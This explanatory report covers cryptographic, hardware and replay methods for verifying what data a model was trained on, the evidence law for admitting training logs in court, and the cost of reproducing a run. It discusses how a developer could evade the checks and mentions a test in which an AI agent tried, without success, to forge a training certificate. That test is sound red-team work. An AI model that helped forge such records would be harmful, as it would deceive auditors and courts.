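A training transcript is the developer's own account of the run, and an auditor can test it only afterwards. Researchers have looked for records that require less trust in the developer. A mathematical proof can accompany the computation, a chip can sign a statement identifying the program it ran, or a separate program can monitor the run and recheck random steps. These methods differ enormously in the resources they need, and each requires a court to trust something other than the developer.

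### Proving the computation

Zero-knowledge proofs, which can compare private records without revealing them, can also cover a training run. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023) sets out what such a proof should establish. The developer publishes its training algorithm and commitments to its dataset and final weights. It then proves that it has a dataset and a model that match the commitments, and that the algorithm produced the model from the dataset. A checker, such as the books' authors in the hypothetical case, could check the run without seeing the dataset or the weights. They would have to trust the cryptography and the translation of the training program into equations, but not the developer or its machines.

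This only helps if checking a calculation takes less work than repeating it. Freivalds' algorithm shows how that is possible for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of training. Suppose the developer claims that A · B = C for these matrices, with semicolons between the rows:

A = (1 2; 3 4), B = (5 6; 7 8), C = (19 22; 43 50)

The checker picks a random vector, say r = (2, 1). It computes B · r = (16, 22) and then A · (B · r) = (60, 136). C · r is also (60, 136), so the claim passes. If the developer had written 51 instead of 50, C · r would be (60, 137). For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, computing the full product the usual way takes a trillion multiplications, while the check takes 300 million.

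Proof systems use more elaborate checks, and the cryptography makes the proofs slow to produce. Garg and colleagues tested their system on logistic regression with 262,144 records and 1,024 features. Training took about 1 second, and producing the proof took 4,208 seconds, not counting a preparatory phase that they didn't time. Checking the proof took about 27 seconds, so repeating the training would have been quicker for a model this small.

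The checks also need exact arithmetic. On a GPU, rounding would make A · (B · r) and C · r differ slightly even if the developer were honest. Existing systems therefore convert the calculation to fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of digits after the point. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) objects that the proof then covers a different computation from the one the GPUs ran. A developer that trained its model in the ordinary way couldn't use such a proof for the weights it serves.

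*zkDL* (2023) claims to be the first zero-knowledge proof of training for deep neural networks. It lets the developer prove layers and steps together instead of one after another. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) also designed proofs for deep networks. Later systems prove LoRA fine-tuning, which trains only a small set of added weights. Peigné and colleagues describe VeriLoRA as the first of these. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* combines the proofs of all the steps into one file of 4 to 6 megabytes, which takes less than 0.2 seconds to check. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves only how well the finished weights predict text that an auditor chooses. It leaves out the optimizer and the backward pass, which computes the gradient.

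| System | What the proof covers | Time to produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Complete training of a logistic regression | 4,208 seconds |
| *zkDL* (figure from Liu and Sharma) | One update of a network with 10 million weights | Under 1 second |
| VeriLoRA (figure from Peigné and colleagues) | One LoRA update on a model with 13 billion weights | About 250 seconds |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | One LoRA update with texts of 2,048 tokens | 17 to 31 seconds |
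| *zkLLMPoT* | The main operations in testing a model with 13 billion weights | 131 seconds |

The figures for LoRA look encouraging, but these proofs don't cover how the base model was trained. If the developer fine-tuned its old model on clean data, the proof would be correct, but the books' influence would remain. *zkLLMPoT* doesn't establish how the weights were produced either, but an auditor could use it to learn the model's loss on chosen pages from the listed books without seeing the weights. The developer has to commit to the weights before it learns which pages the auditor chose.

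*Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) also avoids proving every training step, and instead proves that the finished model is close to an optimum. This would be of little use for a language model, because many different sets of weights fit the same data about equally well.

### A design for the largest models

Peigné and colleagues cite an estimate that existing methods would multiply the computation needed for training by about 500,000. At that rate, a run that normally takes a month would take some 40,000 years on the same machines. They believe a different design could reduce the developer's overhead to 2–10% for a model with 405 billion weights.

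Their design avoids most of the proving work by proving only samples of the computation. Before training, the developer commits to the dataset, the starting weights and a description of one training step. The run must be deterministic. At every step, the GPUs compute Merkle roots of six sets of intermediate results in each layer, and the developer publishes the roots in a hash chain. Devices installed by the auditor hash the traffic between the developer's machines, because otherwise the developer could publish consistent roots for a computation that never took place.

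The auditor later picks a step and some entries in its results at random. The developer reruns the step from stored weights and proves that the chosen entries are correct and match the published roots. The proof covers the GPUs' actual rounding because it splits each floating-point number into integers for its sign, exponent and digits. If 1% of the entries in a result are wrong, the probability that a check of 4,605 random entries misses them all is 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰.

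That makes a sampled step very hard to fake, but proving each one takes a lot of computation. Peigné and colleagues estimate that proving one step of the 405-billion-weight model takes about 26 trillion constraints, the elementary equations of the proof, and that 1,024 GPUs can process about a billion per second. One step would occupy all of those GPUs for about seven hours. The auditor could therefore test only a small share of the steps, and a book used only in untested steps would go undetected, as it can in a replay.

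The paper's title claims more than its evidence supports. Nobody has built the system, and the overhead is an estimate based partly on measurements with a 7-billion-weight model. Peigné and colleagues list 13 open problems and think a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months. They regard the backward pass as the greatest risk, since nobody has proved it for a complete language model in the GPUs' own arithmetic. A fundamental obstacle there would require redesigning the protocol. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or traffic between GPUs inside one machine. A run of this size would also have roughly 100 to 1,000 silent hardware errors, and a skilled developer could disguise deliberate changes as more of these errors.

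### Chips that sign what they run

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature that isolates a program from the rest of the computer, including the operating system. It also provides attestation. As *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains, the hardware hashes the software when it starts and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. Anyone who knows the hash of an approved program can then confirm that the machine started that program.

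*Laminator* (2024) uses attestation to produce "property cards", signed statements about a model and its training. Its prototype runs on Intel SGX, which protects programs on ordinary processors, but those processors are too slow to train a large language model. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) addresses this by keeping the weights and the optimizer in the protected program, sending the gradient calculation to an unprotected GPU, and recomputing a random part of the GPU's work. Newer Nvidia GPUs have their own protected mode, which encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPUs and among the GPUs. The checker receives one signed report from the processor and another from the GPU.

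For the hypothetical run, the auditor would first have to read and approve a training program. The program would hash every shard before using it, stop if a hash wasn't in the dataset manifest, and sign the hashes of the starting and final weights. The hardware would attest to the program, and the program would attest to the shards and weights. The GPU would do its usual arithmetic, so the overhead should be far lower than for a zero-knowledge proof. Attestation doesn't track individual calculations, so model size has little effect on the signature.

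The court would have to trust the manufacturer, the isolation and the auditor's reading of the code. An attested program can still have flaws, for example if it also accepts data over the network. A measurement at startup also misses later changes. *EnclaveX* (2026) addresses this with a component in the protected operating system that measures training and inference programs while they run.

Physical access is a more serious weakness in a retraining dispute. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, notes that users of protected cloud machines must trust the cloud operator to secure the hardware against physical attacks. If the developer owns its data centre, anyone relying on the attestation must trust the developer instead. A court could reduce this risk by requiring the developer to train on machines run by an independent cloud company. *OVIG* adds that recent research has found risks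 in the processor's internal design and in the host computer, and calls hardware attestation "an important but incomplete trust boundary". Someone who extracted a signing key could attest to a run that never happened.

### Recording every step and rechecking a few

In Liu and Sharma's system, a small attesting program fingerprints the weights at every step, replays about 1% of the steps and signs a certificate of the whole run. Before the first step, it records the hash of the starting weights, the hash of the compiled training function and a single-use number. It also measures the size of the function, because a developer could otherwise hide training data inside it. It then handles each step as follows:

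1. It records a fingerprint of the weights, a hash of the optimizer's state and hashes of the declared batch.
2. The training program computes the update, and the attesting program records the new fingerprint and state.
3. The attesting program derives a number between 0 and 1 from a hash of these records. If the number is at most 0.01, it challenges the step.
4. It reruns a challenged step on the declared batch and compares the result with the record.
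5. It signs the record with a key that it uses only once.

The developer can't predict the challenges, because each one depends on results it has already submitted. It also can't repeat the run until it gets favorable challenges, because the verifier allows one attempt per single-use number and rejects any run the developer aborts. A court would need to make an exception for genuine crashes. The weights at the end of one record must match those at the start of the next, so the developer can't add an unrecorded step between them. To use a tainted book, it would have to declare a clean batch and train on a different one.

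If a challenge always exposes the switch, the odds follow the same formula as for replaying random segments. If the developer spreads a single book's 13 or so sequences over 13 steps, the chance of detection is 12%. Putting them all in one batch lowers it to 1%. The chance reaches 95% if the developer cheats in about 300 steps, so trying to hide all 200,000 books would almost certainly fail. Raising the challenge rate to 10% would increase the chance for the 13 steps to 75%, but would mean rerunning a tenth of the training.

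The fingerprint keeps the records small because the fixed matrix Q that multiplies each weight matrix has far fewer columns. If a row of weights changes by δ and Q has l columns, then

δ · Q = 0 and δ ≠ 0 together imply that δ has at least l + 1 nonzero entries.

For instance, if a row has 4,096 weights and Q has 41 columns, any change to the row that leaves the fingerprint intact must alter at least 42 weights. For each challenged step, the program therefore also compares one randomly chosen weight exactly. This second test is unlikely to catch a change to only a few weights. In a model with 2 billion weights, it would hit one of 42 altered weights about once in 48 million challenges. The mathematical guarantee is therefore weak against a developer that finds a useful change that leaves the fingerprint intact.

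However, ordinary training on a hidden book would change the fingerprint, and Liu and Sharma's experiments suggest that useful changes that leave it intact are hard to find. They tried to alter the output of a 100-million-weight model without changing its fingerprint, even restricting the changes to directions that the fingerprint should not register. Every change that meaningfully affected the output still showed up in the fingerprint. In other tests with 1% of steps checked, the system reliably detected added data, which Choi and colleagues' memorization test misses.

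Liu and Sharma tested models with between 100 million and 2.02 billion weights. On the largest, they measured overhead of at most 19% in time and 11% in memory while training on 100 million tokens with two Nvidia H100s. The hypothetical run has 20,000 times as many tokens. The GPUs in that test spent much of their time exchanging data, which let the system copy records during the exchanges.

Whether the certificate can prove that a book is absent depends on what the verifier has. Liu and Sharma distinguish open training, in which the verifier has the model and the training data, from open weights, in which it has only the final model. Their exclusion query checks that a sample was not used. According to the caption of their overview table, the system protects against false claims of exclusion only with open training. With open weights, it protects only against "inclusion attacks", the use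 of undeclared data. The table itself, however, marks the absence of test data from the training data as certifiable in both settings. A court should rely on the caption's narrower claim and give the auditor the training data as well as the weights.

The certificate contains a hash of every sequence of L consecutive tokens in each declared batch, where L is fixed. To check whether the batches include text from a listed book, the auditor computes the same hashes for the book and looks for matches. This exact search can miss near-duplicates.

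The system still depends on the assumption that the developer can't tamper with the attesting program. In their formal security argument, Liu and Sharma assume that a cryptographic proof links this program to the rest of the system. Their working version uses scrambled code instead to save time, and they don't claim that this is completely secure. They had no full professional audit, but they gave the software to an AI agent running Kimi K3 and asked it to produce a false certificate. It hadn't succeeded after eight hours. A developer facing a large judgment could put far more effort into forging one. Running the attesting program on protected hardware that the developer doesn't control would make the assumption easier to accept.

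### Replaying on different hardware

*OVIG* also relies on random replay, but lets auditors use different GPUs from the developer. It was designed for a customer that pays another company to fine-tune an open model. The customer publishes the data and training rules. Someone then repeats a short part of the run on several types of GPU to measure how much honestly computed gradients differ between them. After training, a committee replays randomly chosen stretches and rejects any whose gradients differ from the developer's by more than that amount.

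Comparing distributions of gradient differences catches deviations that a single distance between weights can miss. In tests on language, vision and diffusion models, none of the attacks succeeded, including one that adapted to the limit. The system increased computation by 14.3%. On Qwen3, saving evidence every 2,000 steps instead of every step reduced storage by a factor of 1,996. Across different data, text lengths and GPU types, the limit rejected at most 1.1% of honest work.

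These results apply only partly to a retraining dispute. The attacks included dropped data, outdated updates and lower precision, but not a few pages of a novel added to a large batch of similar text. *OVIG* aims to catch only deviations whose gradients exceed the limit, and it excludes attacks on the optimizer's state. It assumes that most committee members are honest and that the trainer will act rationally to avoid losing a deposit. A developer that could save hundreds of millions of dollars by cheating might risk the deposit. Liu and Sharma's exact recheck leaves less room for small changes, but their attesting program must run alongside the developer's own training program.

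### Tying the record to the model in use

Each method ends with a commitment to a set of weights, but the auditor still has to check whether those are the weights being served to customers. With Liu and Sharma's system, the auditor multiplies the served weights by the same matrices Q and looks for the resulting fingerprint in the certificate. The auditor also recomputes the checkpoint's full hash and compares some sampled weights. The system can record any self-contained function that updates the weights, so a developer that converts its weights to a more compact format for serving could presumably record that as one more step.

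If the developer won't show the served weights, it can prove where individual answers came from. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes proofs that a committed model produced a given output from a given input, including some that cover a whole generated answer at once. Garg and colleagues note that such a proof can use the same commitment as the proof of training. Peigné and colleagues report that one system, zkLLM, proves a single pass through a 13-billion-weight model in under 15 minutes. That is far too slow to do for every answer, but fast enough for spot checks.

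An auditor could send questions through ordinary customer accounts, keep the answers and later demand proofs for them. If the developer sent 5% of requests to the old model, 59 randomly timed questions would have a 95% chance of reaching it at least once. The developer would need to log the settings and random seed behind each answer, and the parties would have to allow for rounding differences between the proof and the server.

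Protected hardware can do this with less overhead. An approved server program can hash the weights as it loads them and include the hash in a signed report. But each report covers only one server, and the developer could run the old model on an undisclosed machine. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes capturing evidence of every pass through a model and attributing it to a particular machine and time, so that inspectors can check that a data centre runs only approved models. This would require physical monitoring of the data centre, which is a heavy demand for a dispute over a list of books.

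### Why a finished run is too late

A developer can't obtain these records after a run has ended. A chip can attest only to a program it is running, and the auditor's network devices can't hash traffic that has already passed. The attesting program has to choose its challenges while the weights and optimizer state are still in memory. *OVIG* requires its limit and the declared training rules to be set before the first step.

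A developer that kept its data, code and seeds could repeat the calculation later and produce a zero-knowledge proof of the repeat, but with existing systems the fixed-point repeat wouldn't produce the weights that the GPUs produced. Even an exact proof could be of a computation on forged data, as Thudi and colleagues warned, because the developer would choose the dataset commitment after the dispute began. A retraining order therefore has to name the method, the hardware and the date of the commitments before training starts.

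### Whether the committed data were clean

All of these methods can connect the weights to a particular dataset, but if the developer has committed to a dataset that includes a pirated book, the proof will still be valid and the chip will still sign. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* similarly says that protected hardware cannot by itself settle disputes about which data a developer used.

The connection is still valuable because it means the examiner searches the data the run used, not a cleaner collection prepared for the court. Garg and colleagues suggest going further by proving facts about the committed dataset without revealing it. Proofs of absence from a sorted Merkle tree would suit this, provided they refer to the same commitment as the training proof.

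Peigné and colleagues propose using a random sample to prove that a public classifier would flag less than a stated share of the dataset. This can show compliance with a limit such as 1%, but not with a "no bad bytes" order. If the classifier flagged none of 100,000 documents drawn from the hypothetical corpus of 2 billion, the corpus could still contain about 60,000 that it would flag (at 95% confidence).

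The committed data may also include text generated by the old model, and training may start from the old model's weights. Liu and Sharma's system records a hash of the starting weights but does not establish what they contain, so even a perfect certificate could describe a run that began from the old model.

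## Admitting training records as evidence

A US federal court must admit a record under the Federal Rules of Evidence before it can weigh it. Suppose the hypothetical developer has retrained its model, and the writers of the listed books claim that the developer broke the order. The developer offers its dataset manifest and training log, and calls the data engineer who ran the pipeline to testify. A judge would normally hear this dispute without a jury. In such hearings, judges often admit a doubtful record and then give it little weight, so the writers' objections can reduce a record's weight even when they fail to keep it out.

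### Authenticating the manifest and the log

Under Rule 901(a), the developer must produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that each record is what the developer says it is. An engineer can meet this low standard under Rule 901(b)(1) by testifying from her own knowledge that her team's pipeline wrote the manifest on a certain date and explaining where the company has stored it since.

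Rule 901(b)(9) also allows a party to authenticate evidence by describing "a process or system" and showing that it produces an accurate result. To authenticate the log this way, the engineer must be able to explain when the training program writes each line, where it gets the batch identifiers and hashes, who can edit the file, and how her team tested the logging.

Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9) mixes up whether a log is authentic, meaning it really is the log of this run, with whether it is reliable, meaning its contents are correct. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review's online edition, found only 19 federal opinions on authentication under the rule between January 2020 and April 2026. The party offering the evidence had relied on the rule in just two of them. Several courts nevertheless wanted proof of accuracy before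 they would accept an item as authentic, and those decisions could turn authentication from a formality into an argument about whether the log is true.

Courts vary in how much technical detail they expect. In *United States v. Gafford* (2025), a federal appeals court accepted evidence from an Apple AirTag that had tracked missing mail, although the witness didn't know how the device worked internally. In *In re Vinhnee* (2005), American Express lost a claim against a customer who didn't appear to contest it. Its witness couldn't explain how the company's computers protected stored account records from alteration, and a bankruptcy appeals panel upheld the decision to exclude the records. A training log resembles those account records more than the AirTag data, because the company offering the log as evidence also controls the machines that store it. The authors' lawyer will probably ask the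 engineer who had permission to change the log and what happened to it each time the run crashed and restarted.

### Which entries are hearsay

Hearsay is an out-of-court statement that a party offers to prove that the statement is true. Courts generally exclude it because the other side can't cross-examine the person who made it. The Federal Rules define a statement as something a person asserts, so a figure that a program produces by itself is not hearsay.

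In the leading example, *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a man accused of illegally re-entering the United States said that border agents had arrested him on the Mexican side. Prosecutors offered a Google Earth image with a marker at the coordinates that an agent had recorded. A federal appeals court held that the marker and its label were not hearsay, because the program had placed them automatically. A marker placed and labelled by hand could have been hearsay. The court treated errors by the program as a matter for authentication, which would require proof that Google Earth was reliable and accurate. The essay on Rule 901(b)(9) calls this a much higher bar than showing that an image came from the website, and attributes it to the rule's misplaced wording.

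Most of the hypothetical log is machine output, including the step numbers, losses and hashes of the weights. An engineer's note explaining why she skipped ten steps is hearsay if the developer offers it to prove the reason. The manifest contains more human statements. A program computes the hash of each file, but if an employee typed "licensed from supplier X" next to it, that entry is hearsay even though a program later copied it into the manifest. If the employee was repeating what the supplier said about its rights, the entry contains two statements, and each needs its own exception to the hearsay rule. The authors could therefore accept the hashes and object to the source column.

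A party's own statements are not hearsay when its opponent offers them. The authors could therefore use a message in which the developer's employee wrote "keep the books in for now", but the developer would need a hearsay exception to use one in which the employee wrote "the books are out".

### Business records and records made for the dispute

The developer usually needs Rule 803(6), the exception for business records. Someone with knowledge must have made the record, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time of the event. The company must have kept it in the course of a regular activity, and making such records must have been its regular practice. For the manifest's column of sources, the engineer must be able to say that staff record each file's source when they acquire it and do so for every model. The authors would ask whether someone filled in the sources months later,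 and whether the company has a similar manifest for any other model.

Even if the developer meets all these conditions, the authors can keep the record out by showing that its source, or the way the company prepared it, suggests it isn't trustworthy. The Supreme Court dealt with a similar concern under an earlier statute in *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943). A train driver had given his employer a statement two days after an accident and died before the trial, where the railway offered the statement as a business record. The Court refused to treat it as one, even though the railway regularly took such statements, because they were used mainly for lawsuits rather than for running trains.

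This is awkward for a retraining order. The best safeguard against a false manifest is to make the developer deposit it before training, but a manifest that exists only because of a court order looks a lot like the railway's statement. It may still be admissible. Companies keep many records because the law requires them to, and courts accept those as business records. But it would be safer for the order to provide that neither side will object on hearsay grounds to records made in the required form. The authors could still argue that the contents are false.

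Records that the developer kept before anyone expected a lawsuit, such as suppliers' invoices and download logs, are easier to admit and usually more convincing. If the manifest lists 40 suppliers but the accounts department paid 41, the developer has to explain what the unlisted supplier delivered. Courts generally accept a printout made for trial if its data entered the system in the ordinary course of business, but an employee's selection or interpretation of the data may need separate support.

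### Certificates and matching hashes

A developer doesn't always need a live witness to authenticate its records. Under Rule 902, a qualified person can sign a certificate instead, as long as the developer gives the authors notice and lets them inspect both the record and the certificate beforehand. Three kinds of certificate are relevant:

| Rule | Record it could cover | What the signer must be able to state | What the authors would attack |
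|---|---|---|---|
| 902(11) | Invoices for training data | The company made the invoices at the time, in the ordinary course of business and as a regular practice | The signer doesn't know who entered the information, or the company prepared the record for the lawsuit |
| 902(13) | The training log | How the system generates the log, and why the result is accurate | The certificate only asserts accuracy, or the program could read data without logging it |
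| 902(14) | A copy of the manifest from the developer's server | A reliable method of digital identification, normally a hash, shows that the copy matches the original | The original was incomplete or false before anyone copied it |

Courts have rejected weak certificates. The essay on Rule 901(b)(9) describes *Magee v. Noe* (2023), in which a court refused to treat data on a UPS truck's movements as self-authenticating because the certificates did not address the accuracy of the system that collected it. In *United States v. Gogic* (2025), the government had spreadsheets of decrypted messages, allegedly organised with AI. The judge declined to admit them all in advance because the certificate did "nothing to establish the origins or reliability of" the information. A certificate for the training log should therefore give the exact version of the program, how the developer tested it, and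 where each column comes from.

A successful certificate still proves only authenticity. As Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, points out, certification under Rule 902(13) doesn't ensure that the output is reliable. (Judge Jesse Furman chairs the committee that proposes changes to these rules.)

The limit is clearest with hashes, because a matching hash shows that a copy is identical to the original, not that the original is complete or true. Suppose an employee deletes 200,000 rows from the manifest, and an independent examiner copies the file an hour later. The copy's hash matches that of the file on the server, so the examiner can honestly certify the copy. The certificate would be just as correct if the employee had invented every source in the file. *Lorraine v. Markel* (2007), an influential opinion on electronic evidence, accepts hashes for the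 narrower purpose of identifying a document.

Even if the developer deposited the hash with the court before training, a match doesn't show that the file listed everything the program would read. The authors' lawyer would often do better to concede the match and use the time to question the developer about missing entries.

### Summaries and expert opinions

At 50 entries per page, a printed manifest for the hypothetical corpus would fill 40 million pages. Rule 1006 lets a party prove the contents of records this large with a summary, chart or calculation. The records must be admissible, and the other side must be able to examine them at a reasonable time and place. A December 2024 amendment clarified that the summary can be evidence whether or not anyone has introduced the underlying records.

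The engineer could use this rule to present a table of tokens per source. She must be able to say which files she counted, how she counted them, and that the totals match. The authors would check for omitted files and for slanted labels, such as a column headed "clean sources". They could also object if the developer relied on the table but refused to let them see the manifest. A court can protect trade secrets by allowing only the authors' lawyers and experts to see it.

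The claim that none of the listed books is in the corpus goes beyond a summary. It depends on the search method and on how similar two passages must be to count as a match, so the developer needs an expert to support it. In *Loma Deli Grocery Corp. v. United States* (2021), the court similarly suggested that a party would need an expert report to authenticate an algorithm's output, but not the data behind it. In the retraining dispute, the engineer could probably introduce the log, but she couldn't testify as an ordinary witness that a statistical analysis of the log rules out undeclared data.

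Rule 702 sets a higher standard for experts than Rule 901 does for documents. The developer must show that, more likely than not, the expert's knowledge will help the court and the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case. Judges commonly ask whether anyone has tested the method, how often it goes wrong, and whether other specialists accept it.

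An expert on the corpus search should be able to say which copies of the books the search used, whether it covered the actual token shards, and what share of planted scans, excerpts and edited copies it found. The authors would look for kinds of alteration that nobody planted. An expert who replayed part of the run must explain who chose the segments, what hardware the replay used, and when the expert set the tolerance.

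The authors' best objection to the replay may be that the expert's conclusion is too broad. An expert who replayed only a tenth of the run would probably have missed a single hidden book, so the judge could allow the expert to testify that the replayed segments matched, but not that the whole run was clean. The authors could add that researchers have tested forged transcripts only on small networks, so nobody knows the error rate for a model with 7 billion weights.

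### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 clearly covers an expert who relies on AI, but it may not cover AI output that a party offers without an expert. To close this gap, Furman's committee published a draft Rule 707 for comment in August 2025. It would have applied Rule 702's reliability requirements to "machine-generated evidence", except the output of simple scientific instruments. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) objected that, read literally, this would include a computer printout. According to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, a lawyers' association warned that the draft could also make it harder to admit location data and surveillance footage. That first version could easily have covered a training log, at least if it took specialised knowledge to understand how the program produced the log.

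In May 2026 the committee narrowed the draft to cover only "a product of artificial intelligence" that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness testified to it. Furman reports that the party offering such evidence would have to give notice and ordinarily call an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, the court could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The draft defines AI as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people.

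The revised rule would probably not apply to most of a training log. The logging program counts steps and copies hashes, and an engineer who testified to those entries would not be giving an expert opinion. The loss figures are a less clear case because the program computes them from the model's predictions, but they are still measurements of the run rather than conclusions about the dispute.

An automated comparison of the corpus with the books could fall under the rule, depending on the method. Exact hash lookup uses ordinary software. Embedding search uses a trained model to measure similarity and resembles Furman's example, a machine-learning program that compares two works of art. An earlier report, Law360's *AI-Generated Evidence Rule Making Way To Public Comment* (2025), mentions a digital analysis of whether two works are substantially similar in a copyright case. MinHash falls in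 between because it estimates similarity, but with a fixed formula instead of a trained model. The method would matter only if the developer offered the results without an expert, for instance through an employee who had only run the program.

The committee has not proposed the revised draft for publication. *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (Baker Botts, 2026) reports that experts invited to a meeting on 15 October 2026 struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reported on 3 November that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. The essay on Rule 901(b)(9) says the rule could take effect in December 2029 at the earliest. But a judge can already ask the questions in the committee's draft note, such as which records a system keeps and deletes, whether others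 can reproduce its output, and whether the opponent and independent evaluators have access to it.

The committee is also holding a draft Rule 901(c) on deepfakes in reserve. Under that rule, if the authors presented enough evidence that the developer had fabricated a record with generative AI, the developer would have to prove that the record was more likely than not authentic. The rule could apply if a language model had invented sources for the manifest, but it would not apply to a transcript forged by the methods that Thudi and colleagues tested, because those methods search for real data rather than generating it.

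### England and the Post Office prosecutions

Criminal courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that if someone shows that the software may have been faulty, the party relying on it must prove that it was working. Before 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required that party to show from the start that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the accuracy of the document. A developer could have met that test for a training run with crashes and restarts, but only by accounting for those interruptions.

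The Post Office used the newer presumption when it prosecuted sub-postmasters, who ran its local branches, over shortfalls reported by Horizon, its accounting system. The Ministry of Justice acknowledges that courts wrongly convicted hundreds of them on evidence that was false because of faults in the software. The defendants were allowed to rebut the presumption, but Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* argues that this takes evidence a person is unlikely to have without access to the system. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions and strongly criticised the Post Office for failing to investigate and disclose Horizon's problems.

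The authors in a retraining dispute would be in a similar position if they had only the developer's log and no access to its machines. But they would mainly suspect that the developer had trained on their books and left them out of the log, not that its GPUs had malfunctioned. A presumption that the computer worked properly doesn't address that suspicion, because a program can work perfectly on data that its operator never declared.

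The government asked for evidence on reform in January 2025. It proposed to cover evidence generated by software, such as Horizon's accounts, but not messages or photographs that a device merely records. A training log seems to belong in the first group. But the review concerns only criminal cases, so it wouldn't directly change the rules for a civil dispute over copyright or a retraining order.

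Parliament has not removed the presumption. Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records an amendment that would have let a court admit challenged computer evidence only if it was reasonably satisfied that the evidence was reliable. Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment on 10 March 2026, after discussions in which the minister apparently preferred to change the Criminal Procedure Rules. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the sub-postmasters, quoted a letter from the minister saying that French courts require proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered. Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Lord Arbuthnot of Edrom contributions* (2026) quotes him as saying that computer-derived evidence is hearsay, which contradicts the American approach to machine output.

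### Timestamps and ledgers in EU law

EU law has a more specific presumption for some digital records. Under the 2014 eIDAS regulation, a court can't reject an electronic timestamp as evidence just because it is electronic. If the timestamp is "qualified", courts throughout the EU must also presume that its date and time are correct and that the data have not changed since, and anyone who disputes this has to prove otherwise. A qualified timestamp must come from a supervised provider, which takes the time from an accurate source and seals it to the data so that later changes can be detected.

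A 2024 amendment extended this approach to electronic ledgers, which are sequences of records designed to preserve their order and reveal changes. If a ledger meets the requirements for qualified status, courts presume that its records are in the right chronological order and that nobody has altered them.

The hypothetical developer could obtain a qualified timestamp for the root of its manifest before training, then enter a hash of the log in a qualified ledger every hour. An EU court would presume that the root existed on the timestamp's date and that the log entries were in the right order. These presumptions wouldn't bind a US court, where the developer could instead offer a certificate under Rule 902(13).

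## What reproduction costs and who should pay

An expert who has replayed a tenth of a training run will have to explain in court why nobody replayed the rest. The usual explanation is cost. That explanation is weak for the hypothetical model, because renting the computers for a complete repeat costs less than a few months of the expert's time, but it is much stronger for the largest models.

### What the computing costs

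Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for every token, two to make the prediction and four to compute the gradient. The hypothetical run therefore needs

6 × 7 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10²² operations

Many developers have trained on Nvidia's H100 GPU, which can in theory perform almost 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second. If the training program achieves about 40% of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴, the run takes 210 million GPU-seconds, or about 58,000 GPU-hours.

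In a mid-October index of rentals from specialist cloud companies, an H100 cost $2.74 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price was $3.53. Nebius, one of these companies, raised its on-demand price to $4.50 on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026). Repeating the whole run would cost about $160,000 at the transaction price and about $260,000 at Nebius's.

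Efficiency affects the cost at least as much as the hourly rate does. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) use the same method to convert operations to dollars, but they assume that ordinary training reaches only 15% to 35% of peak speed on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower memory and connections. At 15%, the hypothetical run would take about 157,000 GPU-hours and cost $430,000 at the transaction price.

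The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A frontier run of that size would take about 350 million GPU-hours at the speed assumed above. The table compares the two runs at $2.74 per GPU-hour.

| Check | Hypothetical run | Frontier run |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding search of the corpus | 280 GPU-hours, $760 | 2,800 GPU-hours, $7,600 |
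| Memorization test on 1% of every segment | 780 GPU-hours, $2,100 | 4.6 million GPU-hours, $13 million |
| Replay of 50 of 500 segments | 5,800 GPU-hours, $16,000 | 35 million GPU-hours, $95 million |
| Complete repeat | 58,000 GPU-hours, $160,000 | 347 million GPU-hours, $950 million |

Hashing isn't in the table because it costs almost nothing. The search figures assume an embedding model with 100 million weights and, for the frontier run, a corpus of 20 trillion tokens. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says only that leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens. The frontier run takes about 6,000 times as much computing as the hypothetical one, but its corpus is only ten times as large. A thorough search of the text therefore stays cheap as runs grow, while any check that runs the model becomes very expensive.

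The frontier figures are rough. Epoch AI separately estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and $490 million, using rental prices of $1.90 to $2.20 an hour. At $2.74, the same hours would cost about $670 million. Epoch AI says it relied largely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague. Because outsiders can only estimate GPU-hours, a developer that objects to the cost of a repeat should have to disclose its actual figure.

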